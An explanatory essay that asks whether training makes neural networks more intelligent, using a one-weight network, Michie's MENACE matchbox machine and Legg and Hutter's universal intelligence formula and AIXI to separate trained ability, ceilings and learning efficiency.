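# Does training make a neural network more intelligent? Trained ability and ideal maximum ability

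## What it could mean for a network to become more intelligent

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output, mostly by multiplying and adding numbers. Some of these numbers come from the input, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph. The rest, called weights, belong to the network. The network's design determines how many weights it has and how they combine with the input. For a given design, the weights determine what the network does. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a person choosing them by hand. It starts from more or less arbitrary values and adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs come close to the ones the network's makers want. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks with billions of weights.

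Training makes a network better at its task, but whether it makes the network more intelligent is harder to say. Several researchers answered a version of this question in Scientific American's *Can neural network computers learn from experience*, and Sridhar Narayan of the University of North Carolina at Wilmington said that it depends on how one defines "smart". He pointed out that a network can learn to run an electric motor, perhaps as well as a human operator. It will still be unable to do anything else, and people usually mean more than skill at one task when they call someone smart.

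### One step of training

An explainer in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, describes how one teaches a network instead of programming it. The teacher gathers a large number of samples, each of which pairs an input with the output that ought to come back, and these make up the training set. A network with a single weight, w, is enough to show what happens next. It computes

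output = w × input.

Suppose w starts at 1 and the training set has one example, with input 2 and correct output 6. The network outputs 2, which is 4 too low. Training procedures often square the difference so that answers that are too high or too low both count as error, and large errors count disproportionately. The squared error here is 16.

Should w go up or down? Written as a function of the weight, the error is (2w − 6)². Its slope, which mathematicians call the gradient, is 4 × (2w − 6), and at w = 1 that comes to −16. The minus sign means that the error falls as w rises. The update rule moves the weight against the slope, and a small number, the learning rate, controls how far. With a learning rate of 0.05,

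new w = w − learning rate × gradient = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8.

The network now outputs 3.6, and the squared error is 5.76. A second step on the same example takes w to 2.28 and a third takes it to 2.568, each closing 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 3. After ten steps w is about 2.988 and the error is below 0.001. In a large network, training follows the same routine, with a separate gradient for every weight.

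Once w reaches 3, the network also gives 21 for the input 7, which was not in its training data. This is generalisation, or correct performance on cases outside the training examples. Narayan thought it often matters more than the ability to learn a small set of facts. In this case the generalisation comes entirely from the network's design. "Add four" and "square it and add two" also turn 2 into 6, but a network that can only multiply cannot represent either rule. If the teacher had meant "add four", the right answer for 7 would have been 11 and the network would have been badly wrong. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes the general point that nothing can learn from data without assumptions about the data.

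A lookup table could also triple numbers if someone had entered each answer. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) offers a test that distinguishes such a table from the network. A system memorises if its description has to grow with the number of its correct outputs, and it knows if its description stays the same size while the number of correct outputs grows without limit. A table that triples a million numbers needs a million entries, while the network needs only the number 3. The network's description was just as short before training, when w was 1 and it got nearly every tripling wrong, so training gave it knowledge without making it larger.

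### Four things that training might raise

The most obvious candidate is trained ability, which is how well a system with its present weights does a task under stated test conditions. If the test is to give the network the input 2, run it once, and compare its output with 6, then trained ability rises at every step in the example, as the error falls from 16 to 5.76 and on towards zero.

A test with fixed conditions can miss the trained model's ceiling, which is the best performance that anyone could get from the same weights with the best instructions, tools and number of attempts. The one-weight network takes no instructions, but a user can still feed its output back in as a new input. For the network's first three steps, the table shows the error after a single pass and the error after whichever number of passes brings the output closest to 6.

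| Training steps | Weight | Squared error, one pass | Lowest squared error, any number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 5.76 | 0.23 (two passes) |
| 2 | 2.28 | 2.07 | 2.07 (one pass) |
| 3 | 2.568 | 0.75 | 0.75 (one pass) |

After one training step, two passes multiply the input by 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24, so 2 becomes 6.48, which is much closer to 6 than the 3.6 from a single pass. After the second step, two passes overshoot to about 10.4, so the extra pass no longer helps. The second step therefore improved the trained ability but lowered the ceiling of the trained model. When w reaches 3, both are perfect. This toy example doesn't show how often this happens in real networks, but it proves that the two quantities can move in opposite directions. The ceiling of the trained model also means little unless we specify what help is allowed, because a user with a pocket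 calculator could reduce the error to zero with any weight.

Training does not change a learner's ceiling, which is the best performance that its network design and training method could reach with ideal training. The one-weight network was as capable of learning "three times the input" perfectly before the first training step as after the tenth. It can never learn "the input squared", because its output is always proportional to its input. Suppose the training set asks for the squares of 1, 2 and 3, which are 1, 4 and 9. At w = 1 the squared errors add up to 40. Training can reduce the total to a minimum of about 5.43, at a weight near 2.57, and neither more examples nor more passes will enable the network to learn squares. If an engineer added a second weight that multiplies the square of the input, the new network would learn squares easily, but the change in design would have raised the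 ceiling, not the training.

Finally, learning efficiency is how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. Here, each presentation of the example counts as one unit of experience. At a learning rate of 0.05, the network needs eight presentations to bring its error below 0.01. At a rate of 0.01 it needs forty-five, and at 0.125 a single presentation moves w to 3. All three versions have the same maximum ability but approach it at very different speeds.

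Training can give this network a head start on a new task, but it doesn't make the network a more efficient learner. Suppose the new task is "four times the input", with 2 and 8 as the example and the learning rate back at 0.05. Starting from w = 1, the network needs nine presentations to reach the same accuracy as before. Starting from w = 3, where the earlier training left it, it needs six, but each step still closes exactly 40 per cent of the remaining distance. The head start would become a handicap if the new task were "minus one times the input". A measure of learning efficiency has to subtract head starts of this kind, as Chollet insists. Larger networks may be different, because training could in principle change how they respond to later training, which it can't do in a network with only one weight.

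Writers on machine potential do not always separate how quickly a machine could acquire an ability from whether it could acquire it at all. *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2013) observes that people judge animals, including humans, by what they could become, and proposes judging machines the same way. It explains that "potential ability" usually refers to how quickly and how probably a subject will attain the ability, so the term is partly about efficiency. *Cognitive Development and Potential* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017) asks whether a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, could acquire any ability if speed did not matter. This question concerns only the learner's ceiling, and a positive answer would not establish how long the machine would need.

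### What "the system" refers to

Suppose two engineers watch the error fall from 16 to 5.76. One says the system has become more intelligent. The other says it has learned something but is exactly as intelligent as before. They may not disagree, because they use "the system" to mean different things. The first engineer means the network with its current weights, which have changed. The second means the network together with its training procedure, and that procedure would have handled the example the same way at any other time.

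Chollet's formal account supports the colleague's view. It describes an "intelligent system" as having three parts: an internal state, a function that produces a "skill program" from that state, and a function that updates the state in response to feedback. In the one-weight case, the state is the current value of w, the skill program is "multiply by 1.8", and the gradient rule does the updating. In Chollet's own example, the intelligent system is a procedure that builds and trains networks to play games. The finished network at the end of a training run is a skill program, a record of what the system could do at that moment. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, so any intelligence here belongs to the procedure that produced the network. The finished network has skill, but in his terms it makes little sense to ask whether it has become more intelligent.

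In practice, the line between a network and its training procedure is less clear. R. C. Lacher of Florida State University, who also answered in Scientific American, noted that engineers can leave learning switched on after a network is put to use, so that it keeps improving. The system in use is then the network and its training procedure together. Even a language model with fixed weights can respond differently after a user shows it a few examples, which researchers call in-context learning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that this information does not become lasting knowledge in the weights, although the surrounding software may store it, and that responsiveness alone does not prove learning. Still, anyone who claims that a model with fixed weights cannot learn should say whether they mean its weights or its behaviour within a conversation.

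Policy documents add another meaning. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) collects official and academic definitions, one of which defines an "AI system" as one or more models plus the infrastructure, user interfaces and data pipelines that make them work in practice. In this sense, the one-weight network with w = 1.8 and a program that runs it twice would be a better system than the same network run once, even though the model would be the same.

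### What people have meant by intelligence

Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether intelligence means present ability or the capacity to learn. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and both ideas appear throughout. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems", and the psychologist Lewis Terman described it as the ability to carry on abstract thinking. Either description could fit a system that will never learn anything again. Herbert Woodrow, on the other hand, called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and W. F. Dearborn called it the capacity to learn or to profit by experience.

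Some of these definitions give odd results when taken literally. According to the AI researcher Roger Schank, intelligence "means getting better over time". The one-weight network gets better with each step until w is 3, when it is perfect and can't improve further. By Schank's wording, it would then stop being intelligent. By Woodrow's phrase, the network is equally intelligent at every stage.

Many definitions of intelligence cover both what someone has learned and what they could learn. V. A. C. Henmon included the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge a person already has. S. S. Colvin counted people as intelligent insofar as they have learned, or can learn, to adjust to their surroundings. Dictionary definitions mostly cover both too, since they mention acquiring and applying knowledge. The psychologist Hans Eysenck instead distinguished three meanings of the word. Intelligence A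 is the biology of the brain, Intelligence B is what shows in everyday behaviour, and Intelligence C is performance on tests. Intelligence C is close to trained ability, while Intelligence A is closer to the learner's maximum ability, though describing a brain's physiology does not establish its limits.

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they have also turned this definition into a formula. They regard learning as implicit in it, since an agent that could not learn would fail in many environments. That is reasonable for an agent that has to cope with unfamiliar surroundings. The definition is less helpful for a network whose training is over, because it leaves open whether the agent being measured is the frozen network or the network with its training procedure still running.

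In *Defining intelligence*, the psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define human intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through perceptual and cognitive processes. They define artificial intelligence the same way, but with computational algorithms in place of those processes. They specify "maximal" because people do not always use their full capacity, and they cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between measured intelligence and how much people typically engage in intellectual activity. "Novel" excludes tasks that the subject has practised, or has practised something similar to. Tripling 7 is therefore not a novel task for the trained one-weight network, because only the number is new. Gignac and Szodorai would call its success achievement, the word they also use for a student's marks in a subject she has studied. In early 2024 they judged that the evidence on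 AI systems supported achievement and expertise more than intelligence, chiefly because developers often train systems on the content of the tests used to measure them. The distinction between achievement and intelligence does not depend on that judgement, which concerned the systems and tests of the time.

### A frozen model that counts as intelligent

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) gives close to the most extreme version of the present-ability reading. It defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and generate more examples of the same concept. To measure this ability, Ng uses a family of "distinguishers", which are human or automatic judges that score each item between 0 and 1. A rule combines each judge's scores for the given examples into one number, and does the same for the generated examples. The generator is "ε-intelligent" with respect to the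 concept if the two numbers differ by at most ε for every judge in the family.

The one-weight network can serve as a test case. The concept is "a number and its triple", and the examples are (1, 3), (2, 6) and (5, 15). The only judge gives 1 to any pair whose second number is within one per cent of three times the first, and 0 to all others. The combining rule is the average. At w = 1 the network produces (1, 1), (2, 2) and (5, 5), the judge gives each pair 0, and the gap is 1, the largest possible. After ten training steps, w is 2.988, the judge gives every pair 1, and the gap is zero. By the definition, training has made the network more intelligent with respect to tripling. However, a judge with a tolerance of a tenth of a per cent would still give every pair 0, so the result depends on the judge as well as the network. Ng accepts this, and requires a judge's own margin of error to be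 smaller than the ε it checks.

Ng then considers a language model that reliably gives correct answers to some class of problems, and supposes that its internal parameters are fixed and its computation is made deterministic. The model can no longer learn, Ng says, but it is still intelligent within that class of problems. In Ng's framework, learning is a change in the gap over time. Ng calls an agent's competence at a given moment its synchronic capability and its ability to move on to new concepts its diachronic capability, and classes Chollet's measure as a measure of diachronic capability. A system can be highly intelligent but learn poorly, or learn well but not be very intelligent.

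This definition clearly separates trained ability from learning efficiency, and it fits the common practice of calling a chess program strong without asking how it became strong. But it is very broad. Ng counts a system that works by memorising, which *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* would rank below one that knows, and also counts a species that produces new generations. Read literally, the definition would also rate a photocopier fairly highly. Ng answers that intelligence is local to a concept and that more general intelligence covers more concepts. This amounts to accepting Narayan's complaint about the electric motor while still using the word "intelligence".

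Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), by contrast, argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that intelligence consists in the process of attempting, failing and revising, and they object to judging AI systems by their outputs. On this view, a frozen network would not count as intelligent even if it tripled every input perfectly. The training run seems to fit this account better, because the network answers 2, misses by 4, and the procedure revises the weight. But Richardson and colleagues also object that no current agentic AI system, meaning one that carries out tasks on its own, frames the problem it is solving. The one-weight network does not do so either, since a person chose the example, the error measure and the learning rate.

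### Prediction as the best of six candidates

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six definitions of intelligence: scores on IQ tests, complex problem solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency and the ability to predict. It uses a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who judged definitions of vague everyday words by how satisfactory they are and thought it pointless to ask whether they are true. He gave four criteria: similarity to the way people already use the word, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity.

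Prediction is the strongest of these definitions of intelligence. Several of the others mention only that an agent achieves goals, while this one explains that it does so by predicting what each action would lead to and choosing accordingly. The definition is also simple and easy to test, since we can usually check whether a prediction came true. But Chen does not think prediction is enough, because a weather-forecasting system would qualify, and a person who foresees rain but leaves the umbrella at home would score as high as one who takes it. Chen therefore extends the definition to the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction.

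Learning efficiency does poorly in the comparison, but not all of the objections to it are sound. Chen says that the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power, and attributes this assumption to Chollet. Chollet argues the opposite. He wants to control for prior knowledge and experience because an unlimited supply of either can produce skill without intelligence. Chen also argues that children learn better than adults, so on this definition people would grow less intelligent with age, which is awkward for anyone who equates intelligence with speed of learning. A further objection, which anyone who wants to rank learners by a single number has to answer, is that learning curves can cross. If one student learns quickly but slows down at 90 per cent mastery, and another starts slowly but overtakes her there, it is unclear which of them is the more efficient learner.

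Chen appears to say that training can make a network more intelligent, since an improvement in the accuracy of prediction "is naturally an increase in intelligence", even if it is confined to one domain. The drop from 16 to 5.76 would qualify. But Chen also denies that today's AI agents are intelligent, because they mostly react to inputs, do not simulate the future unprompted, and have no benefit of their own to pursue. Either statement alone would misrepresent Chen's view. They are compatible only if a system can become more intelligent while still lacking other things it needs to count as intelligent.

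Chen wants "intelligence" to have one meaning that applies to both people and machines. Carnap's own experience with "probability", which Chen recounts, gives some reason to doubt that this will work. Carnap concluded that scholars had been using "probability" for two separate concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the relative frequency of an event in the long run, and that no broader concept could cover both. "Intelligence" may also refer to two separate concepts, the ability to solve hard problems and the capacity to acquire capacity.

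## A matchbox machine that learned noughts and crosses

Donald Michie was a biologist at the University of Edinburgh without ready access to a computer. Around 1960 he built a matchbox machine that learned to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). He called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine. As with the one-weight network, anyone can see everything that training has changed, in this case by opening the boxes and counting.

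*Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes the design of MENACE, which always moves first and plays noughts. It has 287 boxes, one for each position it can face, with rotations and reflections of a position sharing a box. Each box holds coloured beads, and each bead's colour stands for a square MENACE could play next. A human operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it. The beads run to the front, where a V-shaped partition catches one, and the colour of that bead decides the move. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Machine Learning Explained*, counts 304 boxes, and calculates that MENACE would need 2,201 if rotations and reflections had separate boxes.

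After the game, the operator adjusts every box used in it. After a win, the drawn bead goes back with three more of its colour. After a draw, it goes back with one more, and after a loss, the operator removes it. The box for the first move starts with four beads of each colour, boxes for the second move with three, the third with two and the fourth with one. A single bead therefore changes the odds more late in the game. Michie wanted this because later moves probably contribute more to the result.

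### One box through a loss and a win

Suppose MENACE opens in the centre and its opponent replies in the middle of the top row. Seven squares are free, but the left and right halves of the board mirror each other, so the matchbox for this position needs only four colours of bead. It starts with three beads of each colour.

In the first game an amber bead comes out, and MENACE plays the bottom left corner. The opponent takes the top right corner, which blocks a diagonal of noughts and puts two crosses in the top row. MENACE should block the row by playing the top left corner, but a random bead sends its nought elsewhere and the opponent completes the row. The operator takes away the amber bead.

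In the second game the same position comes up, and the bead drawn is red, for the bottom middle square. The opponent replies carelessly at the side, the next bead happens to give a move that creates two threats at once, and MENACE wins. The red bead goes back in its box with three more red ones.

| Colour | Square | At the start | After the loss | After the win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Top corner | 3 of 12 (25%) | 3 of 11 (27%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
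| Black | Middle of a side | 3 of 12 (25%) | 3 of 11 (27%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Amber | Bottom corner | 3 of 12 (25%) | 2 of 11 (18%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| Red | Bottom middle | 3 of 12 (25%) | 3 of 11 (27%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |

Both adjustments went the wrong way. Amber is a winning move, because a nought in the top left corner would then have blocked the crosses and made two threats. Red leads only to a draw if the opponent answers correctly. The mistake in the first game was the third move, which the operator also penalised. Its box held two beads for each of five free squares, so the chance of repeating the mistake fell from 20 per cent to 11. But the rule provides no way to distinguish the good move from the bad one that followed it.

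So how does the machine get better? Each time a colour comes out, its pile changes on average by

3 × (chance of a win) + (chance of a draw) − (chance of a loss).

A move that wins half its games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter gains an average of 1.5 beads per use. One that wins a quarter, draws a quarter and loses half still gains 0.5. Both moves gain beads, but the better one gains them faster, so its share of the beads rises and the machine picks it more often.

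Luck compounds in the same way. Michie later simulated the machine on a computer, using a rule that multiplied the odds of a move instead of adding beads. He trained two learners against random play, and neither became infallible. He thought the reinforcements were almost certainly too strong, so the program settled on moves too early and never fully corrected this. He then changed the program to compare each result with the average of past results, so that a draw counted as a success after a run of defeats and as a failure after a run of wins.

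### Why improvement needs no reasons

The bead rule uses only which beads came out and how the game ended. No part of MENACE represents why a move worked. As Brooks points out, the machine has no concept of three in a row, which is the first thing an adult would explain to a child.

Brooks also shows how little the operator needs to understand. He replaces the drawings on the boxes with numbers and gives the operator a printed table. The opponent hands over a string of nine characters, and the operator looks it up, opens the numbered box, draws a bead, changes one character and hands the string back. An operator could do this for thousands of games, and improve the machine's play, without knowing it was a game. Amber is a good move because of the geometry of the board. That geometry affects how often amber wins, and the wins affect the beads. The bead count can therefore come to track the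 reason amber is a good move, even though it contains no explanation of that reason.

The same argument applies to any process that selects by results. Such a process needs a source of variation, a score, and a way to keep what scored well. In MENACE these are the shaking of the box, the result of the game and the beads. The process doesn't need an explanation of why something works, so long as better alternatives score better on average. But it stops without variation. Once a box has lost its last bead of a colour, MENACE can't choose that move from that box again, even if the move was good.

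Martin Gardner (1962), in *How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play*, designed an even simpler machine, with 24 boxes, for a game with three chess pawns a side on a three-by-three board. Each box starts with one bead for each legal move. After a loss, the operator removes the bead for the machine's last move. After a win, the beads stay the same. Gardner called the untrained machine an idiot with no strategy. In the typical tournament he charts, it lost 11 of the first 36 games and then played perfectly. He also reports that Stuart Hight of Bell Telephone Laboratories built an 18-box machine for the game of nim that played almost perfectly after about 30 games. Much the same procedure could train machines for all three games because it contains no information specific to any of them.

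### Turing's ignorant teacher

Alan Turing, who had worked with Michie at the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, described learning in similar terms a decade before MENACE. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He regarded learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and recommended including a random element in the search, noting that evolution relies on one too. He expected an experimenter to be faster than evolution, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would cure it, though the search can proceed without knowing causes. He did not think that "reward" and "punishment" implied any feelings in the machine, since he defined them only by their effect on what it would do next.

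Turing remarked that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", even if the teacher can partly predict its behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. MENACE's teacher can get that picture by counting beads, but may still not know why the machine plays as it does. If 43 per cent of the beads in a box are red, the move they stand for could be strong or, as in the worked example, lucky. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) later defined machine learning by the accuracy, amount and cost of the information a machine can deliver, and treated the information's intelligibility to the user as an additional goal.

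Turing also saw a drawback in teaching by reward and punishment alone. Roughly speaking, the pupil can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A game against MENACE has three possible results, so its result conveys at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58. A tournament of 220 games conveys less than 350 bits, about as much as a short typed sentence.

### What changes with a gradient

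MENACE can test a move only by playing it, whereas a gradient shows which way to adjust a weight without trying any other value. This makes the search far less wasteful, but the gradients that moved the single weight towards 3 held no more information than the beads did about why an answer was right. A gradient also requires an error that changes smoothly with the weights, which the result of a board game does not do by itself. Reinforcement learning in neural networks therefore often combines trial and error with gradients. The network produces varied outputs, something scores them, and a gradient makes the rewarded outputs more likely.

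A more important difference is that a network uses the same weights for all its inputs, whereas a bead affects only its own box. An early draughts program falls between the two. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Arthur Samuel, 1959) reported that a computer had learned in 8 or 10 hours of play to play better than the person who programmed it. Samuel gave the program an incomplete list of features that might matter in a position, but didn't tell it how much each should count, or even whether it was good or bad. The program adjusted the weight of each feature itself, and every adjustment changed its assessment of all positions with that feature, including positions it had never encountered.

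### What training raised

MENACE's trained ability rose, though by how much is uncertain. Gardner reports that its first tournament against Michie lasted 220 games over two days. The machine was drawing consistently after the twentieth game, so Michie tried unsound moves to try to trap it. He gave up after losing eight games out of ten. Brooks could not get a simulated MENACE to play that well, and suspects that Michie chose his early games to teach the machine and later played rather randomly. Gardner's account partly supports this, since Michie's unsound moves gave the machine chances to win, and its final run of victories therefore reflects his risky play as well as its skill.

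Brooks's simulations are better evidence because he switched learning off before each test. He trained MENACE for 4,000 games against one of three opponents: a random player, a perfect player, and a player that moved randomly a quarter of the time and perfectly otherwise. He then tested it against all three. The figures are typical percentages of wins, draws and losses.

| Training opponent | Against random | Against perfect | Against mostly perfect |
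|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 / 13 / 28 | 0 / 24 / 76 | 27 / 19 / 53 |
| Random | 86 / 8 / 6 | 0 / 28 / 72 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| Perfect | 71 / 15 / 14 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 38 / 48 / 14 |
| Mostly perfect | 90 / 8 / 2 | 0 / 99 / 1 | 56 / 42 / 2 |

The second column shows that MENACE never loses to the perfect player after training against it. But it still loses 14 per cent of its games to an opponent that moves at random, because the perfect player avoids many positions and the boxes for those positions never change during training. Training against random play barely helps against the perfect player, and in some runs it left MENACE less than half as good against that player as it had been before training.

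Training did not change the learner's ceiling, which Michie fixed when he laid out the boxes. Every position MENACE could face had a box and every essentially different move had a colour, so some arrangement of beads plays perfectly, and no training can do better than that. Training can, however, lower the ceiling of the trained machine. With unlimited attempts at each game, even an untrained MENACE would sooner or later play it perfectly, since every good move is already in its box. Training makes those perfect games common, but a few unlucky losses can remove the last bead for a good move, and the machine can then no longer make that move.

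MENACE learns less efficiently as it trains. In a new box with three beads of each of four colours, one win raises the chance of drawing the winning colour from 25 to 40 per cent. In a box with 300 of each, the same win raises it to only 25.2 per cent. Training therefore slows the machine's later learning, whereas in the one-weight network it could not affect later learning. Brooks's simulated boxes sometimes held more than 35,000 beads in total. He tried not adding beads to any colour that already had a hundred, but this mostly made learning even slower.

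Even at the start, MENACE learns slowly by human standards. Brooks gave a random player two rules: complete three in a row if possible, and otherwise block the opponent from doing so. With these rules, it won 86 per cent of its games against a random opponent and lost 4 per cent, about the same as MENACE after 4,000 games against such an opponent. A child can learn both rules in a minute, though the child already understands what a row is.

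Nothing that MENACE learns in one box carries over to another. If it learns to complete a diagonal in one position, it is no more likely to complete a diagonal or a row in a position with a different box. It does treat rotated and reflected versions of a position alike, but Michie built that in by giving them the same box before the first game. MENACE couldn't play on a four-by-four board because it has no boxes for those positions.

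### Learning without intelligence?

It is easy to argue that MENACE learns without being intelligent. It improves through experience, so it learns in the everyday sense. But it cannot pursue a novel goal, which Gignac and Szodorai require of intelligence, and it fails the test in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* because each new position it handles needs another box. Brooks adds that it does not know what a game is. A well-trained MENACE would have some intelligence at noughts and crosses only under a definition like Ng's, which accepts memorisation.

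One reply is that a neural network differs from MENACE only in degree. Training a network also means adjusting numbers according to results, without giving it reasons. Generalisation comes in degrees too. One of Michie's boxes covers up to eight arrangements of the board, one of Samuel's weights covers every position with a certain feature, and a network's weights can cover far more. Networks may also have sharp limits. *How well do matchboxes learn?* (2017), a discussion of Brooks's essay on the website MetaFilter, quotes a question he put to DeepMind, whose Go program had beaten the world champion. He asked how the program would have done if the board had changed from 19 by 19 to 29 by 29 on the day of the match. Brooks estimated that the human champions would have adapted.

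The reply is right that the absence of reasons from a training rule does not rule out intelligence, since evolution has no reasons either and it produced people. Some human skills may also develop much as MENACE's did. Brooks's example is balance, which people adjust by whether they fall over and cannot put into words. The reply is weaker on generalisation. MENACE carries nothing it learns in one box over to another, which is a better reason to deny that it is intelligent. Using shared weights instead of boxes, as Samuel did, could remove this objection, but the new machine would still not understand why its moves were good.

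## An ideal learner with unlimited time and teaching

The one-weight network and MENACE both had ceilings that training could not raise. Defining intelligence as the learner's ceiling should also give sensible results for learners without such obvious limits. Two examples from theory are AIXI, a perfect learner that nobody can build, and the universal Turing machine.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

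Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a sum over every environment μ in a set E:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action |
| μ | An environment: a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward |
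| E | All environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from its first action onwards without end |
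| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence (the letter is a Greek capital upsilon) |

An environment can be as simple as a game in which someone tosses two coins each round and the agent wins a dollar for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one. If they are heavily biased, a better agent detects this after a few rounds and changes its guess. Simple environments like this have the most weight in the sum, because an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts only about a thousandth as much.

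Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36, but the explorer catches up at round 640. Which agent is better depends on how much early rewards count relative to later ones. When the rewards in an environment can't add up to more than 1, they have to shrink eventually, and the way they shrink determines how much a slow start lowers an agent's total.

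### Learning is already in the score

Suppose there are only two environments, and each is a game with a left lever and a right lever. In the left game only the left lever gives a reward, and in the right game only the right lever does. The reward for a correct pull is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so a perfect player gets 1 in total. Suppose also that the left game takes three bits to describe and the right game takes four, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/16.

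| Agent | Reward in left game | Reward in right game | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts left, switches if unpaid | 1 | 0.5 | 0.156 |
| Starts right, switches if unpaid | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Pulls at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.094 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0.063 |

The agent in the top row learns. In the game where pulling right pays, its first pull earns nothing, so it switches and collects all the remaining rewards. But its score doesn't rise between the first round and the second, because the score is for the complete rule, "pull left, and switch if that pays nothing". The score therefore already includes the effect of whatever the agent will learn during its lifetime.

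Suppose an engineer trains this agent on the right game, saves a copy and tests the copy from the beginning with no record of earlier rounds. A frozen copy always pulls right, so it plays the right game perfectly, but its score falls from 0.156 to 0.063, below that of an agent that pulls at random. A copy that can still learn and starts with the lever that last gave a reward scores 0.125. But if an agent that starts right trains on the left game, it becomes one that starts left, and its score rises from 0.125 to 0.156.

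Like the informal definition, the formula gives an answer only once we specify which agent it measures. Training doesn't change the learner's score over its whole history, but a trained copy's score can rise or fall, and a frozen specialist usually scores low. For this reason, Legg and Hutter give IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low score. They rank it below a program that only keeps a table of which action has produced the most reward after each observation, which is little more than a version of MENACE that works for any game.

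### AIXI and its limits

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined several years earlier. AIXI starts by giving every environment in E its weight from the formula. After each observation, it shifts the weight towards environments in which that observation was likely. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. In the two-game example, AIXI is the agent that starts left, because the left game is twice as likely and one pull reveals which game it is.

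AIXI has maximum intelligence before it has observed anything. It doesn't yet know the rules of chess, so Deep Blue would presumably win their first game. Playing more games would make AIXI much better at chess without changing its intelligence score. This is the clearest case for treating intelligence as a learner's maximum ability, because calling AIXI unintelligent before it has learned anything would seem to confuse intelligence with knowledge.

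Even AIXI doesn't do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a man who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or No?" He hands over the note each time the player says "Yes", until the thirteenth round, when he shoots any player who says it. An intelligent player would notice the pattern, say "Yes" and die, while a player who missed the pattern might survive. AIXI takes the actions that are best on average, given what it has observed. Some environments don't allow recovery from early mistakes, but in those that do, AIXI's play approaches the best possible.

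The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. If another language took three bits to describe the right game and four to describe the left game, the agent that starts right would score higher. Legg and Hutter reply that switching between reasonable languages changes any complexity by at most a small constant, but even a small change in complexities can alter which agent scores higher, as it does here. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that some choices of language can make AIXI behave very badly, and concluded that the intelligence measure is subjective.

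Nobody can compute the score exactly in any language, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, add that reaching the score would take infinite time in each of infinitely many environments. The formula also counts rounds, not seconds, so an agent that thinks for a century before each move scores the same as one that gives the same answers at once. They describe a test that can be stopped at any time and gets harder and faster as the subject succeeds. The result depends on the complexity and speed the subject reaches. In an early prototype, which did not yet adapt to the subject, people did not clearly outperform some classical learning algorithms. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo took this as a sign that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly.

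### A blank machine that can learn anything

A universal Turing machine can imitate any other computer, given the right program and enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop would be one if it had unlimited storage. According to Proudfoot (2017), Turing suggested that a baby's cortex is an "unorganised machine", largely random in its construction, which suitable training can organise into a universal machine or something like it.

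Hernández-Orallo and Dowe apply the idea of potential ability to Turing machines and ask which abilities, including universality and intelligence, a machine could come to have. They separate permanent potentials from temporal ones, which they called transitory in an earlier version of the work, *Potential Properties of Turing Machines* (2012). On a natural reading, the difference is whether the machine could gain an ability for good or only for a while. For example, suppose someone gives a universal machine a program that plays noughts and crosses and ignores any input that isn't a move. The machine then plays perfectly but is no longer universal, because it can't learn anything else unless someone restarts it. George Barmpalias and Dowe have studied the probability that a universal machine stays universal however much random input it receives.

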